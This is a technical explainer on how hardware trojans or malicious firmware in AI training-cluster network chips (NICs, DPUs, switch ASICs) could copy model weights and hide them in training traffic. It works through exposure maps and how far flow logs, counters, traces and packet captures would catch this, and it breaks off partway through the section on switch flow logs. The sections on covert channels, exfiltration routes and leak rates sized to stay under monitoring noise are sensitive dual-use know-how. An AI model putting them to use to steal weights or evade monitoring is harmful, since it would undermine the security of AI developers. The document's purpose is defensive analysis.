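# Hardware trojans in network chips that hide model data in AI training traffic, and whether monitoring would detect them

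## Training-cluster networks and the chips that run them

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which exchange data at every training step to stay in sync. The chips in the network cards and switches that carry this data handle pieces of the model throughout training. A hardware trojan, meaning a malicious change made to a chip during its design, manufacture or packaging, could in principle copy some of this data and hide the copy in ordinary-looking traffic. The concern is based on what these chips can do by design and on past tampering with simpler network equipment. Defenders usually rely on tools such as traffic logs, packet captures and limits on outgoing data. Whether these would reveal the copying depends on how a training network moves data and what each chip does in the process.

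### One block of gradients, from GPU to GPU

During training, each GPU works through its own batch of data and computes gradients, numbers that give the direction and size of the correction each model parameter needs. The GPUs must then add their gradients together through a collective operation, a data exchange among a group of GPUs. All-reduce sums the values from all the GPUs and gives every GPU the total, while all-gather collects the pieces that different GPUs hold and gives every GPU the full set. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of a full set of gradients as the number of parameters times the bytes per value, which comes to two terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes per value.

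Suppose one block of those gradients in GPU A's memory has to reach GPU B in another server. The training program calls all-reduce, and a communication library, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, starts a small program on each GPU in the group. As *An Extensible Software Transport Layer for GPU Networking* (2025) describes, the program on GPU A copies the block into one of the transport buffers that the library keeps in GPU memory.

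*SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) describes how software instructs a network interface card (NIC) to transfer data. Each connection has a queue pair, with one queue for sending and one for receiving. Software writes an entry into the send queue that gives the type of operation, the location of the data at each end and the length. It then writes to a "doorbell", a register on the NIC. The NIC fetches the block from memory by itself, sends it, and posts a completion entry when it has finished. This is called remote direct memory access (RDMA), because one machine's NIC reads or writes another machine's memory without either operating system handling the data.

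Older systems first copied the block from the GPU into the server's main memory, where the NIC could read it. GPUDirect RDMA, which *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) dates to 2013, removed that step by letting the NIC read and write GPU memory directly over PCIe, the bus that connects the chips inside a server. According to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), NCCL uses this direct route only when the NIC and the GPU are connected to the same PCIe switch, and otherwise goes through main memory.

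The NIC cuts the block into packets and adds headers to each one. On an Ethernet network the usual protocol is RoCEv2, which carries RDMA inside UDP/IP packets that any Ethernet switch can forward. The main alternative is InfiniBand, which uses the same queue pairs but has its own links, switches and packet format. Some NICs support both. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) lists 800 Gb/s InfiniBand and two 400 Gb/s Ethernet links as options for the same NVIDIA chip. The choice affects monitoring because tools that summarise IP traffic work on RoCEv2 but not on native InfiniBand packets.

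Each switch on the way reads the packet's destination, picks an outgoing port and forwards the packet. The receiving NIC writes the contents directly into GPU B's memory and returns an acknowledgement. In the ring version of all-reduce, GPU B adds the block to its own gradients and sends the sum to the next GPU, and so on until every GPU holds the total. GPUs in the same server or rack often exchange data over separate short links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, so that traffic never reaches a NIC.

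### Why the host sees so little

Before the first transfer, the operating system helps register the memory that the NIC may use and map the doorbell into the program's address space. After that, sending a block takes only a few memory writes by the program and a fetch by the NIC. Host firewalls and packet-capture programs hook into the operating system's network stack, which RDMA traffic bypasses.

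Newer software removes the CPU as well. In GPU-initiated networking, GPU threads write the queue entries and ring the doorbell themselves. Baydamirli and Unat point out that these steps look like any other GPU memory operation, so ordinary profilers miss them. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems shows total counts for a NIC but cannot attribute them to a process or GPU. Baydamirli and Unat's tool avoids these limits by replacing the doorbell page with ordinary memory, reading each request as it arrives and then passing it to the real NIC. The host-side part of the tracing slowed all-reduce by 1.3% on 128 GPUs.

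This is a performance tool, and its use for security is limited because it records only what software ordered the NIC to send. A trojan inside the NIC would act after the doorbell rings, on data the NIC has already fetched, so the record would look normal. The record could still show what the NIC should have sent, for comparison with traffic measured on the wire.

### MRC, the 2026 design

The largest training clusters have moved beyond plain RoCEv2. Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) extends RoCEv2 to spread one transfer over many network paths. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft built MRC with AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA and run it in production.

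In a conventional cluster, each NIC has a single 800 Gb/s link to one network. An MRC cluster can split that link into eight 100 Gb/s links, each to a separate parallel network, called a plane. A switch chip with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s can instead run 512 ports at 100 Gb/s, so two tiers of switches can connect 131,072 GPUs, and no packet crosses more than three switches.

For each connection, the sending NIC keeps a list of paths, typically 128 to 256 across all planes, and switches to a different path with each packet, a technique called spraying. Packets arrive out of order, which does no harm because each one carries the memory address where its contents belong. When a packet goes missing, the NIC stops using that path, resends the packet on another, and probes the old path in the background until it works again.

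The sender also chooses the whole route, using SRv6 source routing. It writes the switches' identifiers, in order, into the packet's destination address. Each switch finds its own identifier at the front, shifts the address to bring the next one forward, and looks up the outgoing port in a table that operators load at installation and generally don't change afterward. The operators turned off dynamic routing in the switches because the NICs steer around failures.

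OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) places MRC in all of the company's largest NVIDIA GB200 supercomputers, among them the Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater machines. Araujo and colleagues give the hardware of four clusters, two of them small testbeds:

| Cluster | GPU and NIC | Switch chips | Planes | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
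| A | NVIDIA GB200, ConnectX-8 | NVIDIA Spectrum-4, Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | 4 × 200 Gb/s | Production pretraining, including a job on 50,000 GPUs |
| B | NVIDIA GB200, ConnectX-8 | NVIDIA Spectrum-5 | 8 × 100 Gb/s | Network tests on up to 42,000 GPUs |
| C | AMD MI355, Pollara | Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | 4 × 100 Gb/s | Testbed, 64 GPUs |
| D | NVIDIA RTX 6000, Broadcom Thor Ultra | Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | 1 × 400 Gb/s | Testbed, 16 servers |

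The design was meant to improve reliability, but it also affects security. With eight planes, spraying leaves a first-tier switch with about an eighth of a given NIC's traffic and a second-tier switch with far less. The NIC still handles every byte, and it now picks the route as well. In an MRC cluster, a trojan in a NIC would therefore have access to more of that NIC's traffic, and more control over its route, than a trojan in a switch. Three companies make all the NICs in the table and two make all the switch chips, so a covert change to one chip design could reach very many machines.

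### What each chip can read, change, delay and create

Three kinds of chip sit on or beside the path. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. A switch ASIC is the chip in a switch that forwards packets. The table lists the capabilities each chip needs for its normal work, since a trojan in the chip would have them too.

| Chip | Reads | Changes | Delays | Creates |
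|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Registered GPU and host memory; all packets in and out | Every header it builds; can drop packets | Sets the sending rate | Acknowledgements, repeat packets, path probes |
| DPU | As a NIC, plus whatever its own services process | As a NIC, under software control | As a NIC | Any traffic its operating system can send |
| Switch ASIC | Headers of passing packets, and contents where nobody has encrypted them | Shifts addresses, marks congestion, trims contents | Holds packets in queues | Mirrored copies for diagnosis; little else |

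A modern NIC is a large chip with many different parts. The ConnectX-8, which Burstein presents, contains an RDMA engine, a programmable packet processor, sixteen RISC-V processor cores for congestion control, an encryption unit, an Ethernet switch and a PCIe switch. Much of this can be reprogrammed. To imitate a faulty network, Araujo and colleagues loaded a small program that dropped incoming packets at random into every NIC of a test cluster. This benign test shows how much control over live traffic a NIC gives to whoever programs it. Encryption on the NIC protects data from the switches further along, but not from the NIC itself, which handles the data before encrypting it.

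Defenders use DPUs as security equipment. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), puts networking and security services on BlueField-3 DPUs so that the services are isolated from the server. Those services are only as trustworthy as the card. In *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC*, Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues (2024) found that smart NICs, which are programmable cards similar to DPUs, do not protect the functions running on them from the card's management operating system. They demonstrated attacks in which that system could read or modify a function's internal state.

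Of the network's chips, a switch ASIC has the least access to any one machine and none to GPU memory, but it handles packets from more of the cluster than the others do. In an MRC network, it also routinely rewrites every packet's destination address, so a monitor that flags any packet changed by a switch will raise constant false alarms.

### Trojans, malicious firmware and tampering in transit

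Chip design involves design houses, factories, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, and vendors of design software. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) notes that any of these parties could insert a trojan. A trojan is usually described as having two parts, a trigger that activates it and a payload that does the harm. Because the trigger condition is rare, an infected chip can pass normal factory tests.

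Malicious firmware differs from a hardware trojan because firmware is software stored on the device, which an owner can inspect, replace or require to be signed. NVIDIA's documentation for BlueField describes a signature check in which code in the chip's permanent memory compares the signing key with a value burned into the chip, and each stage of start-up then verifies the next. A trojan in the silicon would leave the firmware unchanged, so every signature would pass. The check also runs on the chip itself, so it can be relied on only if the chip has not been tampered with.

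In interdiction, someone intercepts a delivery, alters the equipment by any of several methods and sends it on. *Interdiction in Practice* (Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues, 2019) ranks these methods by difficulty. Changing firmware is relatively easy, while changing a finished ASIC is so hard that a trojan there practically requires access to the factory. Changing an FPGA, a chip whose circuits are set by a configuration file each time it powers up, falls in between. The researchers altered that file in a commercial encrypted USB drive, a Kingston model with a US government security certification, and could then recover everything its owner stored. They call the result a hardware trojan but concede that this is arguable. NICs and switch chips of the kind in MRC clusters are ASICs, so an interceptor would find their firmware much easier to alter than their circuits.

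### Three ways to hide data in the traffic

A covert channel sends information through something not meant to carry it. A network chip has three obvious ones.

A trojaned network chip can add packets that no software requested. In a training network, these packets are partly hidden because NICs constantly generate acknowledgements, probes and retransmissions of their own. Extra packets can carry a lot of data, but they also increase the packet count, so someone who compares counts at two points in the network may notice them.

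A chip can hide data in real packets by writing it into header fields whose values can vary without disturbing delivery, such as the path number in an MRC packet. This doesn't change the number or size of the packets, so the evidence is in the field values.

The third method encodes the message in the gaps between packets, which the chip varies by delaying some packets by tiny amounts. Even the packets' contents stay unchanged. Congestion also makes the gaps uneven, and a defender can't examine them without precise timestamps.

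All three need a receiver, another device that can read the traffic and recognize the hidden data. If the receiver is inside the cluster, the data still has to get out of the cluster.

### What is on the public record

The closest published attack on a NIC uses firmware. *NICraft* (Choudhari, Kumar and Rossow, 2025), presented at the European security conference ESORICS, showed that malicious NIC firmware can spy on programs in the host without help from a compromised operating system. The attack exploits how an unmodified system reassembles fragmented IP packets. This lets the NIC fill chosen parts of the processor's cache and later detect which parts another program has disturbed, a technique called Prime+Probe. The researchers used it to build a two-way covert channel between an ordinary application and the NIC that bypassed firewalls and carried 0.1 bits per second upstream and 0.76 downstream.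 The researchers also detected when 20 users were typing, with a precision above 96%.

At 0.76 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes under six minutes, while sending two terabytes of model weights would take more than 600,000 years. This rate is not a ceiling for training clusters. The channel runs inside one server, through the TCP/IP stack that RDMA avoids, and is slow because it signals through a cache. A NIC with GPUDirect doesn't need to use the cache this way because it already reads GPU memory as part of its normal operation. The demonstration is still relevant to training clusters because it shows that code on a NIC can communicate in a way that the host's defences never examine.

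Other researchers have taken control of network cards. In 2010 the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI showed that it could remotely run code in the firmware of a Broadcom NIC, and the vendors then patched the flaw. In their CanSecWest conference talk, *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 and built what they describe as the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that loads before the card's operating system. They then used the DPU to attack the host's memory. This result is more relevant to AI clusters than the older Broadcom work because BlueField-3 is a current data-centre product.

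Tampering with network equipment in the field is also well documented, nearly always in software. The best-known allegation, which dates from the Snowden disclosures and is recounted by Swierczynski and colleagues, is the journalist Glenn Greenwald's claim that the US National Security Agency intercepted Cisco routers in shipment and modified their firmware. Two reports published by The Hacker News in August 2026 give newer cases. *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* describes a group that broke into Cisco routers, captured traffic and suppressed the telemetry that defenders rely on. *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* covers routers that left the manufacturer with two implants in their firmware, one of which was exposed on 203 internet-facing hosts. The Fire Ant case is more instructive for monitoring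 because the intruders controlled the devices that produced the logs.

Trojans in silicon appear in research rather than in the field. *Security of Electrical, Optical and Wireless On-Chip Interconnects* (2023) surveys trojans that copy or redirect packets inside the network connecting the parts of a single chip, and pass them to a colluding program. They resemble a switch-chip trojan at a much smaller scale. *Reflecthernet* (2026) describes a trojan in an Ethernet cable that leaks traffic by radio, nearly all of which can be recovered from three metres away. It works on 100 Mb/s links, which are 8,000 times slower than a current training NIC. The radio route is more troubling, because data that leaves this way never shows up in a network log.

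One search of research preprints and one of news coverage, both in late 2026, found no public case of a trojan in a NIC or switch chip that leaked model data. This is weak evidence of safety, because the searches were limited, few buyers can examine the circuits of a finished chip, and a trojan that worked as intended would give them no reason to try.

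## Trace which model data each chip handles and where it could leave

How hard a trojan is to detect depends partly on how much data it has to send, which depends on what passes through its chip. This can differ widely between two clusters with identical hardware, because the way software divides a model among the GPUs determines which data goes through each NIC. Before buying any equipment, a defender can draw up an exposure map that lists the model data each network chip handles and the links through which a copy could leave.

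### What a thief would want

Weights are the model's trained parameters. They are the main target because a thief with the full set can run the model, and they become more valuable as training goes on.

Gradients take up about as much space as the weights but contain only the corrections for one training step. A thief who already has a copy of the weights could use later gradients to keep it current, but would also need the optimizer state, the running averages the training program uses to work out how far to move each weight. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two averages per parameter. These averages also matter to someone who wants to continue the training, but they aren't needed to run the model.

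Activations are the intermediate results that layers compute for a given piece of text. They reveal something about the training data, and a very large collection might help reconstruct a layer, but they are the least valuable model data per byte.

### What crosses the network

Training programs usually combine several ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs has a full copy of the model and works on different text, so only gradients need to cross the network. Fully sharded training divides the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs. It exposes the most model data of the usual methods, because the weights cross the network twice per batch. A GPU collects each layer's weights from the others with an all-gather before computing that layer, normally discards them afterwards, and collects them again for the backward pass, which computes the gradients.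 A reduce-scatter then sums the gradients and leaves each GPU with the total for its own share.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across GPUs. Avesani and colleagues count four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Operators usually keep this traffic on NVLink, so it doesn't pass through the NICs. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a run of consecutive layers, and each group passes its activations to the next. Expert parallelism applies to models that send each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different GPUs.

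In the table, P is the number of parameters, s the bytes per value, B the number of text sequences in a batch, T the tokens per sequence, d the number of values per token, and k the number of experts per token.

| Activity | What crosses | Size | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients, once per update | P × s | Low without a copy of the weights |
| Fully sharded training | Weights twice per batch, gradients once | P × s each time | High |
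| Tensor parallelism | Activations, four times per layer | B × T × d × s each time | Low |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations forward, their gradients back | 2 × B × T × d × s per boundary | Low |
| Expert parallelism | Activations to the experts and back | Up to 2 × B × T × k × d × s per layer and pass | Low |
| Checkpointing | Weights and optimizer state | P × bytes per parameter of both | Highest |
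| New weights for inference servers | Weights, after each update | P × s per copy | High |

The sizes are for the data itself. The communication method determines how many times each piece travels.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state from which a run can restart after a failure. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the weights take 140 GB at two bytes each, and Adam's two averages per weight add 560 GB at four bytes each. GPUs normally write checkpoints to storage but may also send them to each other. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system in which restarted GPUs fetch the latest checkpoint directly from healthy ones. At 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every 18 minutes, so the complete training state may travel between servers about three times an hour, even in a layout that otherwise keeps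 the weights off the network.

### How much one NIC handles

In a ring all-reduce of S bytes over N GPUs, each GPU sends one chunk of S/N bytes per round. Summing the chunks takes N−1 rounds and sharing the totals takes another N−1, so each GPU sends 2(N−1)/N × S bytes in total. An all-gather needs only the second set of rounds, so each GPU receives (N−1)/N × S bytes, everything except the chunk it already has.

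In this example, the 140 GB model is fully sharded over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each server has eight NICs, one per GPU. Each GPU stores 2.19 GB of weights and receives the other 63/64, or 137.8 GB, in an all-gather.

Much less than that goes through its NIC. In an efficient layout, each GPU fetches only the pieces held by its counterparts in the other seven servers, then shares them with its neighbours over NVLink. The NIC receives 7 × 2.19 = 15.3 GB and sends its own GPU's 2.19 GB, so in each pass it handles 17.5 GB of distinct weights, one eighth of the model.

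As long as the layout stays the same, each NIC handles the same eighth of the model every time, so waiting longer gives a thief newer versions of that eighth but none of the rest. A trojan in the chip's design could therefore expose more than tampering with a single card in transit. The trojan would be in all eight NICs, which together handle the whole model, while one card's traffic reveals at most an eighth of it.

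Other layouts change the answer considerably:

| Layout for the 140 GB model | Weights through one NIC | Gradients one NIC sends per update |
|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded over eight servers | 17.5 GB per pass | 15.3 GB |
| Sharded inside each server, with a full copy in each of eight servers | None | 30.6 GB |
| Tensor parallelism in each server, eight pipeline stages, eight copies (512 GPUs) | None | 3.8 GB |
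| One GPU collects all the weights and sends them to inference servers | 140 GB per update | None |

The second layout needs GPUs with a lot of memory, but it keeps the weights inside the servers during normal training. In the fully sharded case, the share of the weights each NIC handles depends on the number of NICs per server. The servers in OpenAI's large MRC clusters have four NICs each, according to Araujo and colleagues, so each NIC would handle a quarter of the weights, compared with an eighth in a server with eight NICs.

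With eight MRC planes, a first-tier switch gets about an eighth of any one transfer, but in the fully sharded example each piece of the model travels seven times, once to each server that lacks it. If all 64 NICs connect to the same first-tier switch in each plane, and packets are assigned to planes at random, the chance that a given packet's worth of weights misses a particular switch all seven times is (7/8)⁷, or 39%. That switch would therefore handle about 61% of the model in one all-gather and 85% over the two all-gathers in a batch. Spraying packets over many paths protects a single transfer much better than it protects data that crosses the network repeatedly.

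A NIC may have access to more model data than it transmits. NCCL's transport buffers hold a few blocks of data at a time, but newer systems skip the copy into these buffers. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system in which NICs read weights directly from the GPU memory that holds them for inference. Each NIC in that system can access all the weights on its GPU at any time, even when no transfer has been requested. An exposure map should therefore have one column for the data a NIC carries and another for the memory it can reach.

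### New weights in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning creates a flow of nothing but weights. Inference GPUs run the model to produce answers, trainer GPUs use the scored answers to improve it, and the trainers then send the new weights back to the inference GPUs. According to Ye and colleagues, these updates usually happen every few to tens of minutes. At large scale, each update sends terabytes of weights to thousands of GPUs.

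Many frameworks first collect the model on one GPU and broadcast it from there, so the NIC beside that GPU handles every weight at every update. In *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each trainer GPU instead writes its part directly into the memory of the inference GPUs that need it. This method moved a trillion-parameter model from 256 trainer GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.2 seconds. At one byte per parameter, an even split gives each sending NIC about 4 GB of distinct weights instead of the full terabyte. Each receiving NIC handles more, roughly 30 GB plus the layers that every GPU needs, because the experts are divided among only 32 GPUs.

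Trainers and inference servers also arrange the same weights differently. Software that can't work out which worker needs which part has to send every worker a full copy, and *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) found that many frameworks do this. The paper's library works out which parts each worker needs and sends only those. It was designed for speed, since GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of the running time waiting for weights, but it also reduces the number of NICs that handle the whole model.

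That benefit depends on how weights reach the inference servers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes inference replicas that each hold the full weights, which arrive over GPUDirect RDMA without passing through host memory or storage. The NICs of one replica together receive a complete model at every update, and a log of file access would not record the transfer. In *RLBoost* (2025), each training server keeps a full copy of the weights in ordinary CPU memory for remote machines to fetch. This makes updates flexible, but a NIC or DPU that can read any one of those servers' memory could read the entire model.

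### Switches that do the adding

In-network reduction moves the arithmetic of an all-reduce from the GPUs into the switches. Each GPU sends its gradients to a nearby switch, which adds up the values from the GPUs below it and sends one total to the next switch up. The top switch sends the final sum back down the tree. Each GPU sends its S bytes once, instead of almost twice as in a single ring. If 64 GPUs each hold all 140 GB of gradients, each sends 140 GB instead of 276 GB.

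NVIDIA sells this function as SHARP. *EPIC* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an open version for Ethernet, which made training up to 1.38 times as fast on a testbed.

A switch can't add values that it can't read, so this method rules out ordinary encryption from one NIC to another. With a single tree, the top switch handles the complete gradient sum, and also all the weights if the same tree serves the all-gathers of fully sharded training. EPIC supports both operations but not the irregular exchanges of expert parallelism. Its switches also write new packet contents and, in some versions, take part in RDMA connections, so a defender can't assume that they only forward packets.

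The researchers' prototype needs only about a megabyte of memory for the reduction, so each value stays in that memory very briefly. A trojan there would have to select a small part of the data or pass data on as it arrived, unless it could also use the switch's packet buffers.

### The second step, from fabric to boundary

An outsider can use a signal hidden on the training fabric only after some device carries it across the cluster boundary. A trojaned NIC can send packets to other machines on the fabric, but in a closed, single-site cluster the fabric has no route to the internet. To steal data from such a cluster, one chip would have to copy and hide it, and a second device would have to receive it and send it out. The second device might contain another trojan, run malicious software, or just forward what it receives.

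Model data could leave through the storage network. Avesani and colleagues distinguish the training fabric from a frontend network that carries training text, checkpoints, logs and management traffic. Servers usually connect to both, so data could cross between the networks at any server connected to both. An attacker with access to the storage path may not need the fabric, because checkpoints already contain the weights and optimizer state.

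Management networks carry much less data, but they reach almost every device. They could be the shortest way out for a trojan in a switch ASIC, since the switch has no link to storage but does have a management port for settings and health reports. The chip would still have to send its data through the switch's control processor to reach that port. The map should record whether this path exists and where the management network leads.

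DPUs need particular attention because a single card may be able to read a server's memory and send the data out over the frontend network, without a second compromised chip. Some designs also place DPUs directly in the path of training traffic between sites. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which NVIDIA BlueField-3 cards at the edge of a data centre store packets from another site when a switch would otherwise drop them, then send them on once the congestion clears. This makes the network faster, but it also puts a programmable device at the boundary that routinely holds training packets and changes their timing.

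### When the training fabric leaves the building

Links between sites can remove the need for a second device inside the cluster. The largest clusters no longer fit in a single data centre, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites (*Infinite scale*, 2025) and presents the connected sites as a way to train models together (*From Wisconsin to Atlanta*). MRC's source routing also has an extended form for sending packets between clusters (Araujo et al.).

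The data that leaves a building depends on how the sites divide the work. They often use data parallelism. Google used it to train Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested it on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. In the Meta system, several buildings share a single RoCE network. Each building trains one or more copies of the model, and GPUs in matching positions exchange gradients between buildings at every step, or about every 20 seconds.

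A hierarchical all-reduce first adds up the gradients within each site, so only the site totals have to travel between sites. With two sites (N = 2), the formula gives exactly S. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each site would send the other 140 GB of gradients at every step. At Meta's pace of one step every 20 seconds, any hidden signal would be surrounded by an average of 56 Gb/s of legitimate traffic in each direction.

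When sites split a model using pipeline parallelism, they send each other activations instead of weights. *GeoPipe* (2025) does this with RDMA traffic over 120 km optical links. The data exposed on these links is less useful to an attacker than weights would be.

DiLoCo reduces communication by letting each site train alone for a number of steps before sending a hub the change in its weights. The hub combines the changes and returns an update. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated this over long-distance fibre and found that five bits per value were enough for a small test task. An existing version of DiLoCo uses four. At four to five bits, an update to the 70-billion-parameter model takes 35 to 44 GB instead of 140 GB.

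A smaller update isn't necessarily safer, because the hub's reply gives the change in the weights directly and a thief could use it without the optimizer state. Anyone with an old copy of the model could apply each update to keep that copy current. Reddy's procedure also occasionally transfers the exact full weights to correct accumulated errors. The simulated training tolerated errors in most bits of the update, so a normal training curve is poor evidence that the data arrived unaltered.

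Reinforcement learning can send the weights themselves off-site. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, trainers in one data centre sent a nine-billion-parameter model of about 20 GB to inference GPUs in another. The sites were connected only through each server's general-purpose 200 Gb/s NIC, using ordinary TCP. A new set of weights crossed after each training step, which took about a minute. Ye and colleagues' older system sent a separate copy to each of four inference groups. TensorHub sent one copy, which the groups then shared locally, cutting weight traffic between the sites to about a quarter.

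If a cluster occupies a single site, a defender can raise an alarm whenever a training packet reaches the boundary. When training spans several sites, these packets are expected to cross the boundary, and any signal hidden in them leaves too. The thief then needs only a receiver somewhere along the route, such as a tap on the fibre or a compromised device at the far end. Encryption between the sites would hide the packets' contents from that receiver, but not their timing.

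The map also shows which devices to inspect first, namely those that handle weights and have a link out. A single trojan in one of these devices could both capture the weights and send them out. They include the general-purpose NICs in ByteDance's two-site test, the cards on the checkpoint path, and any DPU that can read a full copy of the model in host memory. An ordinary NIC on a closed training fabric may handle just as much of the model, but a trojan there could not get any of it out without using another device.

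## Decide what flow logs, counters and packet captures can show

An exposure map shows which chips to watch, but not what the available instruments would record if one of those chips were leaking data. Operators installed most of these instruments to find faults and slowdowns. To judge whether an instrument could detect a leak, a defender needs to know whether the hidden signal passes the point of measurement and which chip produces the record. A suspect chip's figures can be evidence against it if they disagree with another device's. Normal figures prove very little, because a trojan in the chip may have falsified them.

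In the fully sharded example, one NIC handles 17.5 GB of distinct weights. If a trojan in that NIC added packets at 1 Gb/s, it would use 0.125% of an 800 Gb/s link. That is about 30,500 packets a second at 4,096 bytes each, a common size for RDMA. The trojan would need 140 seconds to send the NIC's whole share of the model.

### Host tools and the NIC's own figures

Packet-capture programs on the server, such as tcpdump, record each packet that the operating system handles, usually with a timestamp precise to the microsecond. They use only some processor time, but they miss nearly all training traffic because RDMA bypasses the operating system.

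The same gap appears in the server's traffic counters. Linux kernel documentation's *Ethtool counters* (2023) groups the counters for NVIDIA NICs by where the counting happens. Driver software on the server's CPU keeps the "ring" counters, which cover packets that pass through the driver. The NIC keeps the "vPort" counters, which are at its internal switch and include RDMA traffic, and the physical-port counters, which describe the link itself. The ring counters can therefore show almost no traffic while the NIC sends at full speed.

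Some NICs have a setting that makes RDMA traffic visible to tcpdump. NVIDIA's *Offloaded Traffic Sniffer* has the card pass tcpdump a copy of the traffic, which can slow the traffic down. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), an open design for a programmable NIC, includes a sniffer that captures 100 Gb/s in both directions without slowing the traffic, and it can leave out packet contents to save space. Both methods rely on the NIC to supply the copy, so neither can show that a suspect NIC is clean.

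NIC counters work well against misbehaving software. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) had one program on a BlueField-3 flood the card with RDMA requests to starve the other programs sharing it. One attack cut another program's bandwidth from 26.6 to 1.6 Gb/s. A second attack produced more than 20,000 PAUSE frames, which signal a sender to stop briefly, and the card's counters recorded them. The counters were reliable because the attack came from a program and the card itself was sound.

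Newer equipment also measures traffic over much shorter intervals. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Ethernet design for AI clusters, which customers run on more than a million GPUs. Its NICs and switches can report measurements every 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds, and the switches also build histograms of bandwidth per microsecond. In one cluster, these measurements showed brief drops in bandwidth, which engineers traced to a background process using up system resources. The 1 Gb/s leak would be much harder to see than those drops, because in 100 microseconds a full link carries 10 MB and the trojan would add about three packets.

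Spectrum-X switches also send each packet through one of the least busy ports, so traffic should spread evenly, and the engineers treat any imbalance as a likely hardware fault or software bug. Checking for imbalance could expose one NIC that behaves differently from its neighbours. It probably wouldn't expose the leak, because up to 3% of production traffic has to arrive in order and is exempt from the balancing, and that is far more than the leak's 0.125%. A trojan in the chip's design would also affect every NIC of that model, so comparing those NICs with each other couldn't reveal it. Running the same job on NICs from two vendors would be a better test.

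### What the software asked for

Traces of the communication software come from the server's CPU and GPUs, so they are independent of the NIC. Several tools already produce them. NCCL Inspector, an NVIDIA plugin, and Mycroft, which modifies NCCL's source code, follow the CPU threads that manage transfers. Aegis, a fault-diagnosis system in production use, records details of RDMA requests and the timing of each collective operation. According to Baydamirli and Unat, all three miss transfers that GPU threads start themselves.

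Their own tool, SigmaTrace, includes these transfers. It can log the time and contents of each request and match requests across servers with synchronised clocks. It has three levels of detail, which Baydamirli and Unat compared in an all-reduce test on up to 128 GPUs:

| Mode | What it keeps | Trace for 1 MB messages | Trace for 128 MB messages | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Totals by source and destination, without times | 3.5 MB | 3.5 MB | Under 2% |
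| Simple | Most operations, with times | 1.7 GB | 11 GB | Under 2% |
| Full | Every request and completion | 13 GB | 81 GB | 8–13% for 1 MB messages, under 2% for 128 MB |

Tracing adds more overhead to GPU-initiated transfers. In a worst-case test with four GPUs sharing one NIC, intercepting the doorbell and reading the request made single small operations 22–46% slower. A complete graph-search program slowed by 11.5%. This part of SigmaTrace works only with NVIDIA GPUs and NVIDIA's Mellanox NICs. It doesn't yet support Broadcom's Thor 2 or AMD's Pollara, the card in one of the MRC testbeds.

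Aggregate mode looks the most practical for continuous security use. Its totals take almost no space and are enough to compare with traffic on the wire, but they have no timestamps, so they can't show when a discrepancy arose.

The trace lists what the software requested, but even a NIC without a trojan sends more than that. Avesani and colleagues attribute the extra traffic to packet headers, ordering, flow control, reliability and integrity checks. For very small requests, this overhead can exceed the data. Kim and colleagues measured 23.1 bytes arriving at the NIC for every 8-byte request. On full-size packets the headers add only about 2%, but 2% of 800 Gb/s is 16 Gb/s, sixteen times the rate of the leak. A defender therefore has to calculate the expected overhead, because any rough allowance would be large enough to hide the leak.

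Past averages are a poor substitute for the trace, because normal traffic can be very uneven. When Baydamirli and Unat traced DeepSeek-V3 answering 200 requests on four servers, the busiest server sent 2.13 times as much traffic as the quietest, even though the requests should have spread the load evenly and nothing was wrong with the hardware.

A NIC or DPU with unrestricted access to host memory could alter the trace, so the server should limit the card to the memory that software has registered for it and send the trace to another machine through a different card.

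### Flow logs and sampled headers from the switches

A switch can monitor a NIC's traffic without relying on the NIC. Hornsberger (2026) describes an addition to Arista's switch software that produces flow logs for RoCEv2 traffic. The switch samples passing packets, and software on its CPU turns the samples into records of which machines communicated.

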